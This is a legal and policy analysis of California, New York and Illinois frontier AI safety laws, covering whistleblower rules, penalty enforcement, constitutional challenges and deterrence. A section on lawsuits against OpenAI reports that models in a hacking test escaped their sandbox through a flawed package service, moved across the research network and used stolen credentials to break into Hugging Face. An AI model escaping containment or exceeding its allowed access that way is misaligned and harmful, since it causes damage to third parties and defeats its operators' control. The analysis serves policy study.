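CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Even if they were right, SB 53 might not protect them, because outside evaluators are not on its list of recipients for protected disclosures.

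Large frontier developers in California and Illinois must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and any action taken. Directors and officers must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except any who are accused of wrongdoing. Anonymity may be hard to protect, since a manager could guess the source if only four people had seen a test result.

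### The burden of proof in California

A covered employee who suffers retaliation in California can sue. The employee must first show that their report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons.

Suppose a safety engineer tells the attorney general on 3 May that her company skipped a test, and the company dismisses her on 20 May as part of 40 job cuts. She produces an email in which her manager complained about the report. The company may win if it can show that it put her on the list of cuts in March. It will probably lose if it drew up the list on 10 May and kept no record of how it chose the names.

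A court can also order temporary relief before the case ends, such as requiring the company to keep the engineer in her job. She only needs to show reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the court must consider whether her treatment would deter other employees from speaking up. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her reasonable legal fees.

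| | California | Illinois | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special protection for safety employees | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anonymous internal channel at large developers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Higher burden of proof on the company | Yes | No | No |
| Express terms on temporary court orders and legal fees | Yes | No | No |

The table compares only the frontier AI acts, and other state laws may fill some of the gaps. The Illinois act forbids retaliation but does not create a right to sue, and its civil penalty clause does not mention retaliation. An engineer dismissed in retaliation in Illinois would therefore probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act.

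Illinois's confidentiality rules also contain a drafting mistake. They exempt employee reports made under "Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably correct the reference, but some employees might not want to rely on that.

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, covers reports of illegal conduct and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. It protects current and former employees and many independent contractors, so it covers more people than SB 53's whistleblower rules. However, it does not require an anonymous reporting channel.

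### The criticism that California narrowed its protection

The California State Assembly (2025) described an earlier version of SB 53 as protecting both employees and contractors. The enacted rules exclude contractors and cover only employees responsible for the relevant risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

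The loss of protection for contractors is serious because companies often bring in outsiders to test their models. Suppose a developer hires a biologist for six weeks to test whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. She may understand the danger better than any permanent employee. But if she warned the attorney general and the company then declined to renew her contract, SB 53's special rules would not help her.

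The burden of proof and the temporary court orders give covered employees real advantages in a dispute, so calling their protection an illusion goes too far. The criticism is much stronger for everyone else who might know about a danger.

### What the November 2026 studies propose

The Carnegie study *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November 2026, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. The study argues that this is a sensible way to learn about a fast-changing technology, since acting too early could lock in bad policies and waiting could expose the public to serious harm.

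SB 53 requires no audit, so California has so far done more to trust developers' reports than to verify them. Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a first step. They recommend that the state strengthen its system for evaluating AI and respond to the possibility that AI could fully automate AI research. They also identify the level of detail in companies' frameworks as one of the most important early choices. That detail matters for audits too, because an auditor needs specific promises to check.

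The state's own report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes much further, recommending that the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release. Newsom presented it on 18 November, after four outside experts had advised on it. They were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations are close to Hadfield and Clark's earlier proposal for licensed private bodies.

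Several of the recommendations would address the weaknesses of the Illinois audit:

- The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise.
- It would consider assigning verifiers to companies, so that a company could not replace a critical one.
- Verifiers would have enough access to test the models, and would give regulators their findings without redactions, according to UA.News.
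- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

Assigning verifiers would do more for their independence than a ban on conditional fees, because a verifier would no longer depend on the company for its next contract. But the state would need enough expertise to match verifiers to companies, and the shortage of qualified people would remain. CalMatters reports another recommendation, that the state put a surcharge on verifiers' fees to help pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This might make audits slightly less attractive. A 10% surcharge, for example, would add $200,000 to a $2 million assessment, so a company might ask for a narrower assessment unless the law fixed its scope.

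The report also recommends an emergency shutdown power. Officials could use it only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, and they would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. Companies would have to show that they could shut down their models.

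Other proposals would require companies to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating the development of more capable AI, and would allow the state to limit the practice. Officials could not easily enforce such a limit from companies' own figures, so these proposals depend heavily on the verifiers' access to internal records.

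## Bringing a penalty case

The attorney general must sue a developer and persuade a court before the developer has to pay a penalty for a false report or a broken promise. Auditors and employees cannot force it to pay. California had apparently not won a penalty under SB 53 by December 2026, and the New York and Illinois acts had not yet taken effect, so no court has settled how to interpret the penalty clauses.

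In the earlier example, a company reported testing a model for three weeks but stopped after two days. Suppose its framework promised the full three weeks, and a safety engineer tells the attorney general what happened.

### From a tip to a judgment

The attorney general would first want the test logs. The office can start with a letter telling the company to keep its records. According to MLex (2026), a legal news service, 15 state attorneys general sent OpenAI such a letter on 4 August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face.

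The next step is usually an investigative subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony that the office can issue before it sues. None of the three acts creates this power, so the office must rely on other state law. California served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that the subpoena did not mean investigators had found a violation.

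If the logs match the engineer's account, the attorney general can negotiate a settlement or sue. In court, the state normally has to show that its version of events is more likely than not true. It does not have to show that anyone was hurt, and the penalty clauses do not require proof that the company meant to break the law.

The state must also prove that the company is a large frontier developer. This could take longer than proving that it skipped the test, because a private lab may not publish its training compute or revenue. The subpoena would need to cover training logs and financial accounts too.

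SB 53 sets no deadline for suing, but California's general rule gives the state one year to seek a penalty created by statute. If the engineer waited 18 months before speaking up, the state might be too late to sue.

### What the state must prove

The acts list four punishable failures, and Illinois adds a fifth.

| Failure | What the state must prove | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or non-compliant document | The act required the document by a certain date, and the developer published or sent nothing, or left out required content | How much detail is enough |
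| False or misleading statement | The statement was materially false or misleading, and concerned catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework | Whether the developer made it reasonably and in good faith |
| Unreported incident | The event met the definition of a critical safety incident, the developer knew enough to start the deadline, and it did not report in time | Whether the event met the definition |
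| Breach of the developer's own framework | The framework in force at the time contained a commitment, and the developer did not keep it | What the commitment meant |
| Missed audit (Illinois only, from 2028) | The audit duty applied, and no qualified, independent third party carried out the audit | Whether the auditor was qualified and independent |

Cutting one test short could lead to several of these claims. The company broke its framework when it stopped after two days, and it made a false statement when it reported three weeks of testing. The state could also argue that the transparency report was non-compliant because it did not accurately summarise the assessment.

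The state could prove the claim about the framework most easily, because it would only have to compare the promise with the logs. An honest and reasonable mistake might excuse the false statement, but not the skipped test.

In New York and Illinois, a missing disclosure statement probably also counts as a missing document. The agency that should have received it can also impose a daily penalty after a hearing, without involving the attorney general. However, both acts, as published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly, apply that penalty to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term neither act defines. A court would probably read the term to mean a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

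Some duties carry no penalty even for large developers. For example, the acts require a developer to keep redacted information for five years and to review its framework every year, but the penalty clauses mention neither duty. A state could penalise a missed review only if the developer had promised one in its framework.

### Who may sue

California and Illinois expressly allow only their attorneys general to sue for these penalties. New York also lets its attorney general sue. Its law does not expressly exclude others, but it does not authorize anyone else to sue.

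Private parties have no claim under the acts for these violations. This is explicit in the New York and Illinois acts but not in California's. California courts, however, generally let private parties sue under a statute only if the legislature clearly intended it. A customer who learned that the company had skipped the test therefore could not sue for the penalty, nor could a competitor that had paid for the full three weeks of testing.

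Someone injured by the model could still sue for negligence and offer the broken promise as evidence that the company was careless. The penalties apply to the developer, not its executives. By contrast, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, filed under that state's general laws, also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

California and New York have been adding staff for this work. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme. New York's attorney general has since created an AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act.

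### The gap for smaller developers

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three acts apply only to large developers. Suppose the start-up in the earlier example, with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, learns that its model escaped its operators' control and injured a worker. If it tells nobody, it breaks the law in all three states, but no attorney general can seek a penalty from it under the acts. The same is true if it publishes no transparency report or lies about its model's risk.

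If the legislatures wanted to protect small companies from heavy penalties, they could have set a lower maximum penalty for those companies and kept the duty enforceable. An incident report needs only a few sentences, and the start-up's model is as powerful as those of much richer companies.

California could probably fill much of this gap with its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business act. Courts let the state use this law against a company that has broken a different statute. The attorney general could argue that failing to report the incident was an unlawful business act, and ask for a court order and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue under this law.

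The start-up would reply that the legislature chose to penalise only large developers, and that the state should not get around that choice. The state seems to have the better argument. The California Supreme Court has held that another statute blocks an unfair-competition claim only if it bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 does not bar the claim, and it does not permit the conduct, because it requires the report. The legislature also provided that the act does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

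A $2,500 penalty for a single missed report would hardly matter to a company that spends $2 billion a year on computing. A court order would be more useful, because ignoring it could put the company in contempt. Private parties can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only if they lost money or property because of the violation, and they cannot collect penalties.

The comparable laws in New York and Illinois are narrower. New York's attorney general can seek court orders against "repeated" or "persistent" illegality in business, which might not cover one missed report. Illinois's consumer fraud law forbids unfair and deceptive practices but does not turn every breach of another statute into a violation. It would suit a case against a small developer for false advertising better than one for failing to report to a state agency.

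### What counts as one violation

All three acts set the maximum penalty per violation, but none defines a violation. Suppose a large developer releases three new frontier models on the same day and publishes one document as the transparency report for all three. It omits the required summaries of the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, then adds them 40 days later.

| Method | Calculation | Violations |
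|---|---|---|
| Per document | 1 document | 1 |
| Per model | 3 models | 3 |
| Per day | 40 days | 40 |
| Per model per day | 3 × 40 | 120 |

At California's limit of $1 million per violation, the maximum penalty could be anywhere from $1 million to $120 million.

The developer would argue that it committed one violation, because the act penalises failure to publish a compliant "document" and the developer published only one. It could cite *Bittner v. United States* (2023). Alexandru Bittner was late in filing five yearly reports on his foreign bank accounts. The government counted 272 violations, one for each account he should have listed each year, but the US Supreme Court counted five, one for each report. This lowered the maximum penalty from $2.72 million to $50,000.

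However, that reasoning may also support counting three violations. The acts require a transparency report for each new frontier model, with facts and risk summaries specific to that model. They let a developer include this information in a larger document, but combining three reports does not obviously turn three duties into one. If the developer had published the reports separately, even counting one violation per document would have given three, and putting them in one file should not change the result.

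Counting violations by the day is harder to justify from the text. New York and Illinois set a daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement, so their legislatures could have written one here but did not. SB 53 has no daily penalty for any violation.

California courts have nevertheless accepted daily counts under laws that set penalties only per violation. In 2017, an appeals court upheld penalties calculated by the day against the online retailer Overstock for advertising misleading price comparisons. The state could argue that the defective report is similar to those advertisements because it also stayed on a public website. The developer would answer that Overstock showed misleading prices to new shoppers every day, whereas the developer made one omission and was slow to correct it.

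In other consumer cases, courts have counted violations by the number of people deceived or messages sent. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that a company selling encyclopedias door to door committed one violation for each person it misled, no matter how many false claims it made to that person. In 2022, an appeals court upheld hundreds of thousands of violations against Johnson & Johnson for misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants.

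Neither method fits SB 53 well. If 100,000 people downloaded the defective report, counting one violation per reader would allow a penalty of up to $100 billion. Large counts gave less extreme results in those consumer cases because the limits were a few thousand dollars per violation. California courts look for a count that is reasonable in the circumstances, and three violations seems the most likely count for this report.

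Framework breaches could be harder to count. If a company promised to test every model and skipped the test for three of them, the natural count would again be three violations. But if it promised to monitor its models continuously and switched off the monitoring for 40 days, the state could call this one long breach or 40 daily ones. The act doesn't clearly support either reading.

New York and Illinois also set a higher maximum for "subsequent" violations but do not define the word. If the state sued over all three models at once, it could argue that the second and third violations were subsequent to the first. The developer could reply that a violation is subsequent only if it happens after a court has penalised an earlier one. The developer's argument is stronger here because all the violations happened on the same day.

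### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. Under SB 53, only the attorney general could have taken that accusation to court.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) confirms much of the complaint's factual basis. OpenAI was monitoring its internal use of the model only after the fact. It admitted that this monitoring "does not protect against harm or prevent the subversion of other safeguards" well enough for a formal safeguards report on internal use.

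In the same document, OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It wrote that it had noticed the ambiguity only recently and would clarify its meaning in future versions. One of its substitute tests for independence was TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer.

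OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and similar laws. It said the model had shown no long-range autonomy in the substitute tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before releasing the model. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, added that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler had found the wording unambiguous.

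To win a case, California would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February, more than three months before the company published its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI would find this hard to deny, because the act had required a published framework since 1 January and OpenAI would have needed another one if the Preparedness Framework did not count.

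The state would then have to persuade the court that the framework required the safeguards whether or not the model was autonomous. The court would give some weight to OpenAI's explanation of what it meant, but the framework should be read as written so that the public can rely on it. If the court accepted the state's reading, OpenAI's admission about its monitoring would be useful evidence of a breach.

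A claim that OpenAI misled the public would be weaker. The company wrote near the start of the system card that it was activating the safeguards, but later in the card it disclosed how it interpreted the framework and what its monitoring lacked. A reader of the whole card would have known about the problem.

No one appears to have sued over this release as of December 2026. If California's one-year limit applies, the state has until about 5 February 2027 to seek a penalty under SB 53.

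The other lapses that Gallagher describes raise different legal problems. xAI released its coding model in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the act cannot penalise that release. Google updated Deep Think six weeks after the act took effect. If Google did replace the underlying model, California could claim that Google published the transparency report a week late, but the state would need Google's internal records to prove the claim.

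### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. California Attorney General Bonta's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It is unclear whether the complaint also alleges a breach of SB 53.

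For the hacking test that led to the incident, OpenAI deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking other systems, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The test environment had one indirect connection to the internet, through a service that fetched software packages. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face.

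Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments. After the earlier subpoena, a spokesperson told CBS News that OpenAI looked forward to giving the state information about the incident and had already strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

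Each possible claim under SB 53 would have had difficulties. A claim that OpenAI failed to report a critical safety incident would contradict the state officials who said the incident did not meet the threshold. A claim that OpenAI breached its Frontier Governance Framework is more plausible, since the framework was in force by July and had to describe how the company managed the risks of internal use. But the state would need to find a specific commitment that the test environment violated.

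Under the general laws, the state does not have to find such a commitment or show that the event meets SB 53's definition of an incident. It can also ask the court to order changes in how the company works, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. But the state must persuade the court that the testing itself was unfair, fraudulent or a nuisance, which is a broader and less predictable question than whether a company kept a written promise.

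States without a frontier AI law can make similar claims. In the August letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) said OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. In a passage quoted by MLex, the Attorney General also warned that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Florida had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June. Florida's complaint contains ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026). Tom's Hardware says Florida later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI working on frontier models without outside oversight. Such an injunction would go far beyond anything a court could order under the three reporting acts.

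### Whether federal law displaces the acts

A developer facing a penalty could argue that federal law preempts the state law. This can happen when Congress expressly forbids state rules, when a company cannot obey both federal and state rules, or when the state law obstructs a federal scheme. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

This defence looked weak in December 2026 because Congress did not appear to have passed a law displacing the acts. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* says that 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed that attempt, and Congress passed the defence bill without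 it.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. A valid FCC rule could preempt one, but the FCC regulates communications such as telephone and broadcasting, and a state would argue that Congress never gave the agency power over AI safety reports.

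The White House sent Congress its own recommendations on 20 March 2026. According to Gallagher, they call for preempting state AI laws but propose no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. If Congress adopted them, the three acts could be preempted without a federal replacement. The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September does not preempt the acts, because it is not federal law.

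In a future statute, Congress could block state laws written specifically for AI but preserve general ones. California could then continue its unfair-competition case against OpenAI but might lose its power to enforce SB 53. Congress would also have to decide whether states could still seek penalties for earlier violations.

California Attorney General Bonta has opposed every federal attempt to block state regulation, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He also joined attorneys general from both parties in urging Congress to regulate large AI models and developers. These positions are compatible because a federal law can set minimum duties and let states add to them.

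### Whether the acts compel speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. A developer could argue that the state cannot force it to publish its views on catastrophic risk, or penalise it for refusing.

Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require businesses to disclose facts about what they sell. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, the state may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. The basic transparency report probably passes this test because it covers details such as a model's release date and the languages it supports.

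The framework and the risk summaries are more vulnerable. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two of the state's disclosure laws in 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful material. In both cases, the court objected that the state was making companies give opinions on contested subjects.

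A developer could say the same about SB 53, because experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The state could reasonably reply that SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, rather than which lawful speech a company should allow on its website. The law also lets the developer choose its own tests and thresholds. The summaries describe work the developer has done, so they are more like product safety test results than political opinions.

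California has so far prevailed in a related case. In December 2025, xAI challenged, partly on free-speech grounds, a different California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend that law. The ruling was preliminary, however, and a state can more easily defend facts about training data as uncontroversial than judgements about catastrophe.

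A court could strike down the duty to publish risk summaries but keep the duty to send incident reports to the state, because SB 53 and New York's act both keep their remaining provisions in force if a court invalidates one. Penalties for false statements are also easier to defend, at least in advertising and other commercial speech, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. An executive's remarks about AI risk in a political debate would receive more protection.

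### Whether the acts burden interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, or burden interstate trade far more than a law's benefits to the state justify. A developer could argue that one state is in effect regulating a model built elsewhere and sold across the country.

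The three acts do not favour local companies, so a claim of discrimination would be difficult. Their effect on other states is also less of a problem than it once seemed, because in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. The court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although almost all of the pork sold there came from other states.

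The developer would therefore have to show that the burden clearly outweighs the benefit. It could point to the different reporting deadlines, the separate registrations and the Illinois audit. But it can use largely the same framework everywhere and report incidents by the shortest deadline, so the extra cost is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The argument would be stronger if states adopted rules that no single policy could satisfy, for example if one state required a developer to publish a test result that another required it to keep secret.

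New York reduced its own risk by covering only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such clause. If a Texas company with no California office trained a model and used it only in Texas, it could argue that California has no power to demand its internal-use summaries. That argument would be much harder for a company with staff or customers in California.

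## How large the penalties are and whether they deter

A court decides how much a large frontier developer must pay for breaking one of the three acts. The highest penalty for one violation in any of the three states is $3 million. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in about 80 minutes.

### The limits in the statutes

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
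| First violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Later violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million | Up to $3 million |
| Missing or false disclosure statement | No registration duty | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the agency's costs | Same as New York |
| Court orders under the penalty clause | None | None | None |

The $1,000 daily penalty adds up to $365,000 over a full year. The company with $20 billion in revenue takes in $1,000 in less than two seconds, and a company at the $500 million threshold does so in about a minute.

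The $10 million limit that some summaries give for California comes from an earlier version of SB 53 and does not appear in the enacted text, as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) confirms.

In all three states, the penalty must depend on the severity of the violation, but the acts set no minimum and no method for measuring severity. A court would probably consider how much danger the company created, whether it acted deliberately and how quickly it corrected the problem. A company that published a report two days late because its website failed might pay $10,000, while one that hid a failed weapons test might pay the full $1 million. Under the New York State Senate's text, a developer can also argue that someone else was responsible for any harm, which could reduce the penalty if the state relied on that harm to show severity.

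In Illinois, penalties go into a fund that the attorney general can use, with the legislature's approval, to enforce state law. Penalties from one case could therefore help pay for the next, though a single $1 million penalty would not cover many lawyers and technical experts.

### How the limits fell

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied its main penalty to the cost of training. The attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the market price of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, training a model with 5 × 10^26 operations costs $694 million, so the limits would have been about $69 million and $208 million.

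Those penalties would have applied only if the violation killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The current acts allow much smaller penalties but do not require such harm or threat. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general seek court orders and damages.

The original RAISE bill capped penalties at $10 million and $30 million. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The caps were therefore 10% and 30% of the smallest budget it covered, percentages that New York's legislators may have taken from SB 1047. But a fixed cap becomes a smaller share of training budgets as they grow, and $10 million would have been 1.4% of the cost of the $694 million model.

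The rewrite cut both amounts by 90%, bringing them closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. It also removed the attorney general's express power to ask for a court order. SB 53's limit had also fallen by 90% in 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. Illinois then adopted New York's new amounts and applied them to missed audits as well.

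Part of the reduction in New York makes sense because the duties changed too. A $30 million penalty seems modest for releasing a dangerous model, which the original bill banned, but harsh for filing a form late. However, the lower limits also apply to serious violations of the current acts, such as lying about a dangerous test result.

### When a fine deters a company

Economists often analyse deterrence with a model that Gary Becker published in 1968. A company that cares only about money breaks a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. A fine deters such a company only if:

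chance of being penalised × number of violations × fine per violation > gain

Suppose a company commits one violation, faces a 10% chance of a penalty and would have to pay the full $1 million. Its expected penalty is $100,000. That is enough to deter it from skipping a report that costs $20,000 to write, but not from skipping a test that costs $500,000.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The larger company can also gain far more by releasing a model early. If a new model added 1% to its revenue, it would bring in $200 million a year, or about $548,000 a day. A two-day delay would therefore cost about $1.1 million in gross revenue, slightly more than the maximum penalty for a first violation.

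The company in the earlier example stopped a three-week test after two days. Suppose it has $20 billion in revenue and does this in 2028, when all three states require a framework. It saves 19 days, worth about $10.4 million in extra revenue. If 40% of that is profit, it gains about $4.2 million.

The company may have committed three violations by failing to follow its framework, publishing a non-compliant transparency report and making a false statement. The table shows how likely a penalty would have to be to outweigh the gain if every court imposed the maximum.

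| What the courts accept | Total penalty | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| One violation, in California only | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| Three violations, in California only | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| Three violations in each state, all at $1 million | $9 million | Almost half |
| Three violations in each state, with the $3 million limit for the second and third in New York and Illinois | $17 million | About a quarter |

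California's penalty would not deter this company even if it were certain to be caught. Either New York or Illinois could deter it alone if the second and third violations were penalized as subsequent violations, which would bring the maximum to $7 million. The chance of paying that much would have to be above 60%, though a smaller chance could be enough if more than one state sued.

These figures omit several factors. A late release may postpone some sales rather than lose them, which would make the gain smaller, although a company in a close race might lose customers to a competitor for years. The company would also have to pay lawyers, its executives would spend time on the case, and customers might stop trusting its safety claims. The chance of a penalty is unknown because no state appears to have won one.

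The model also assumes that someone at the company makes this calculation. Many compliance officers follow the law because it is the law, and an engineer under pressure to finish might cut a test short without thinking about penalties. A larger fine would deter that engineer only if managers responded by supervising tests more closely.

### When reporting costs more than silence

A company that reports an incident may invite a lawsuit far more expensive than the penalty for hiding it. Suppose an incident could lead to a $50 million lawsuit. The company thinks there is a 20% chance of the lawsuit if it reports, and a 10% chance that the state will discover the incident if it stays silent. If the state discovers it, the company must pay for both the lawsuit and a $1 million penalty.

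Expected cost of reporting: 20% × $50 million = $10 million

Expected cost of silence: 10% × ($50 million + $1 million) = $5.1 million

The penalty adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of silence, and it would have to exceed $50 million to make reporting cheaper. The state could get the same result with the $1 million penalty by raising the chance of discovery to about 20%, which makes audits and whistleblowers especially valuable. However, the calculation somewhat understates how well the current acts deter silence, because a court would probably treat a company more harshly for concealing an incident than for reporting it.

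A larger penalty also cannot make a company report an incident it has not noticed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and notes the company's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Because the reporting deadlines depend on what a developer knows, a large penalty for late reports could even give a company a reason to monitor its models less closely, unless its framework or another law required it to monitor them.

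The narrow definition of an incident also limits deterrence. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If all 80 had been reportable and OpenAI had reported none, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would have been $80 million. But state officials concluded that even the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, so raising the limit to $10 million would not have changed what OpenAI owed for failing to report it.

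### The European cap

The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (roughly, gross revenue) in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, which is close to the threshold for a large developer in the three states.

The table treats a euro and a dollar as equal for simplicity.

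| Yearly revenue | EU maximum | EU maximum as a share of revenue | One $1 million state penalty as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 15 million | 30% | None, because the company is not a large developer |
| 500 million | 15 million | 3% | 0.2% |
| 20 billion | 600 million | 3% | 0.005% |
| 400 billion | 12 billion | 3% | 0.00025% |

(The state penalties would apply only once the company in the second row had slightly more than $500 million.)

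A 1% chance of a €600 million fine has an expected cost of €6 million, which is more than the company gained by cutting its test short. European regulators could therefore deter the company even if they seldom caught anyone, provided it believed they would impose the maximum fine.

Fines under the EU's AI Act would probably fall below the maximum. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, consider the seriousness and duration of the infringement, and keep the fine proportionate. European privacy law has a higher cap, 4% of turnover for the most serious infringements, but the largest fine in its first several years, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was only about 1% of Meta's revenue. A 1% fine would still cost a company with €20 billion in turnover €200 million.

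The Commission can also fine a provider that withholds requested information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model for evaluation. These fines make it harder for a company to benefit from hiding evidence. The state acts have no equivalent penalty, although a company that ignored a state subpoena could face sanctions under other laws.

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have fined any provider under them by December. Four months is very little time for such a case, since the Commission must investigate, tell the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. So far, the European cap shows how large a fine a legislature was willing to allow, but not how a fine changes companies' behaviour.

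### The case for low limits

Most of the reporting duties are cheap to meet. A company that employed ten people at $300,000 each to write its documents would spend $3 million a year, or 0.015% of $20 billion in revenue. Leaving out one report would save little, so even a small penalty could be enough to deter the omission. This argument is weaker for promises in the framework, because keeping them can delay a valuable release.

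A small penalty can also lead to larger losses. If a court finds that a company lied about its tests, customers may leave and injured people may use the ruling in their own lawsuits. OpenAI already faced lawsuits from at least eight states over its chatbots when California sued it in November, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In a settlement described in Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, a large social media company agreed to pay 47 states and several other jurisdictions up to $17.1 billion over harm to young users, which is 17,100 times California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

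But that settlement concerned alleged harm to many people. A company that skips a safety test may harm nobody for years, and an injured person may never learn that the company skipped it. General liability therefore deters harm better than it deters withholding a report.

A stronger reason for restraint is that large penalties could make companies less candid. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and that depends on companies' willingness to write down what they know. They already have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, and it would be much stronger if a broken promise could cost 3% of revenue.

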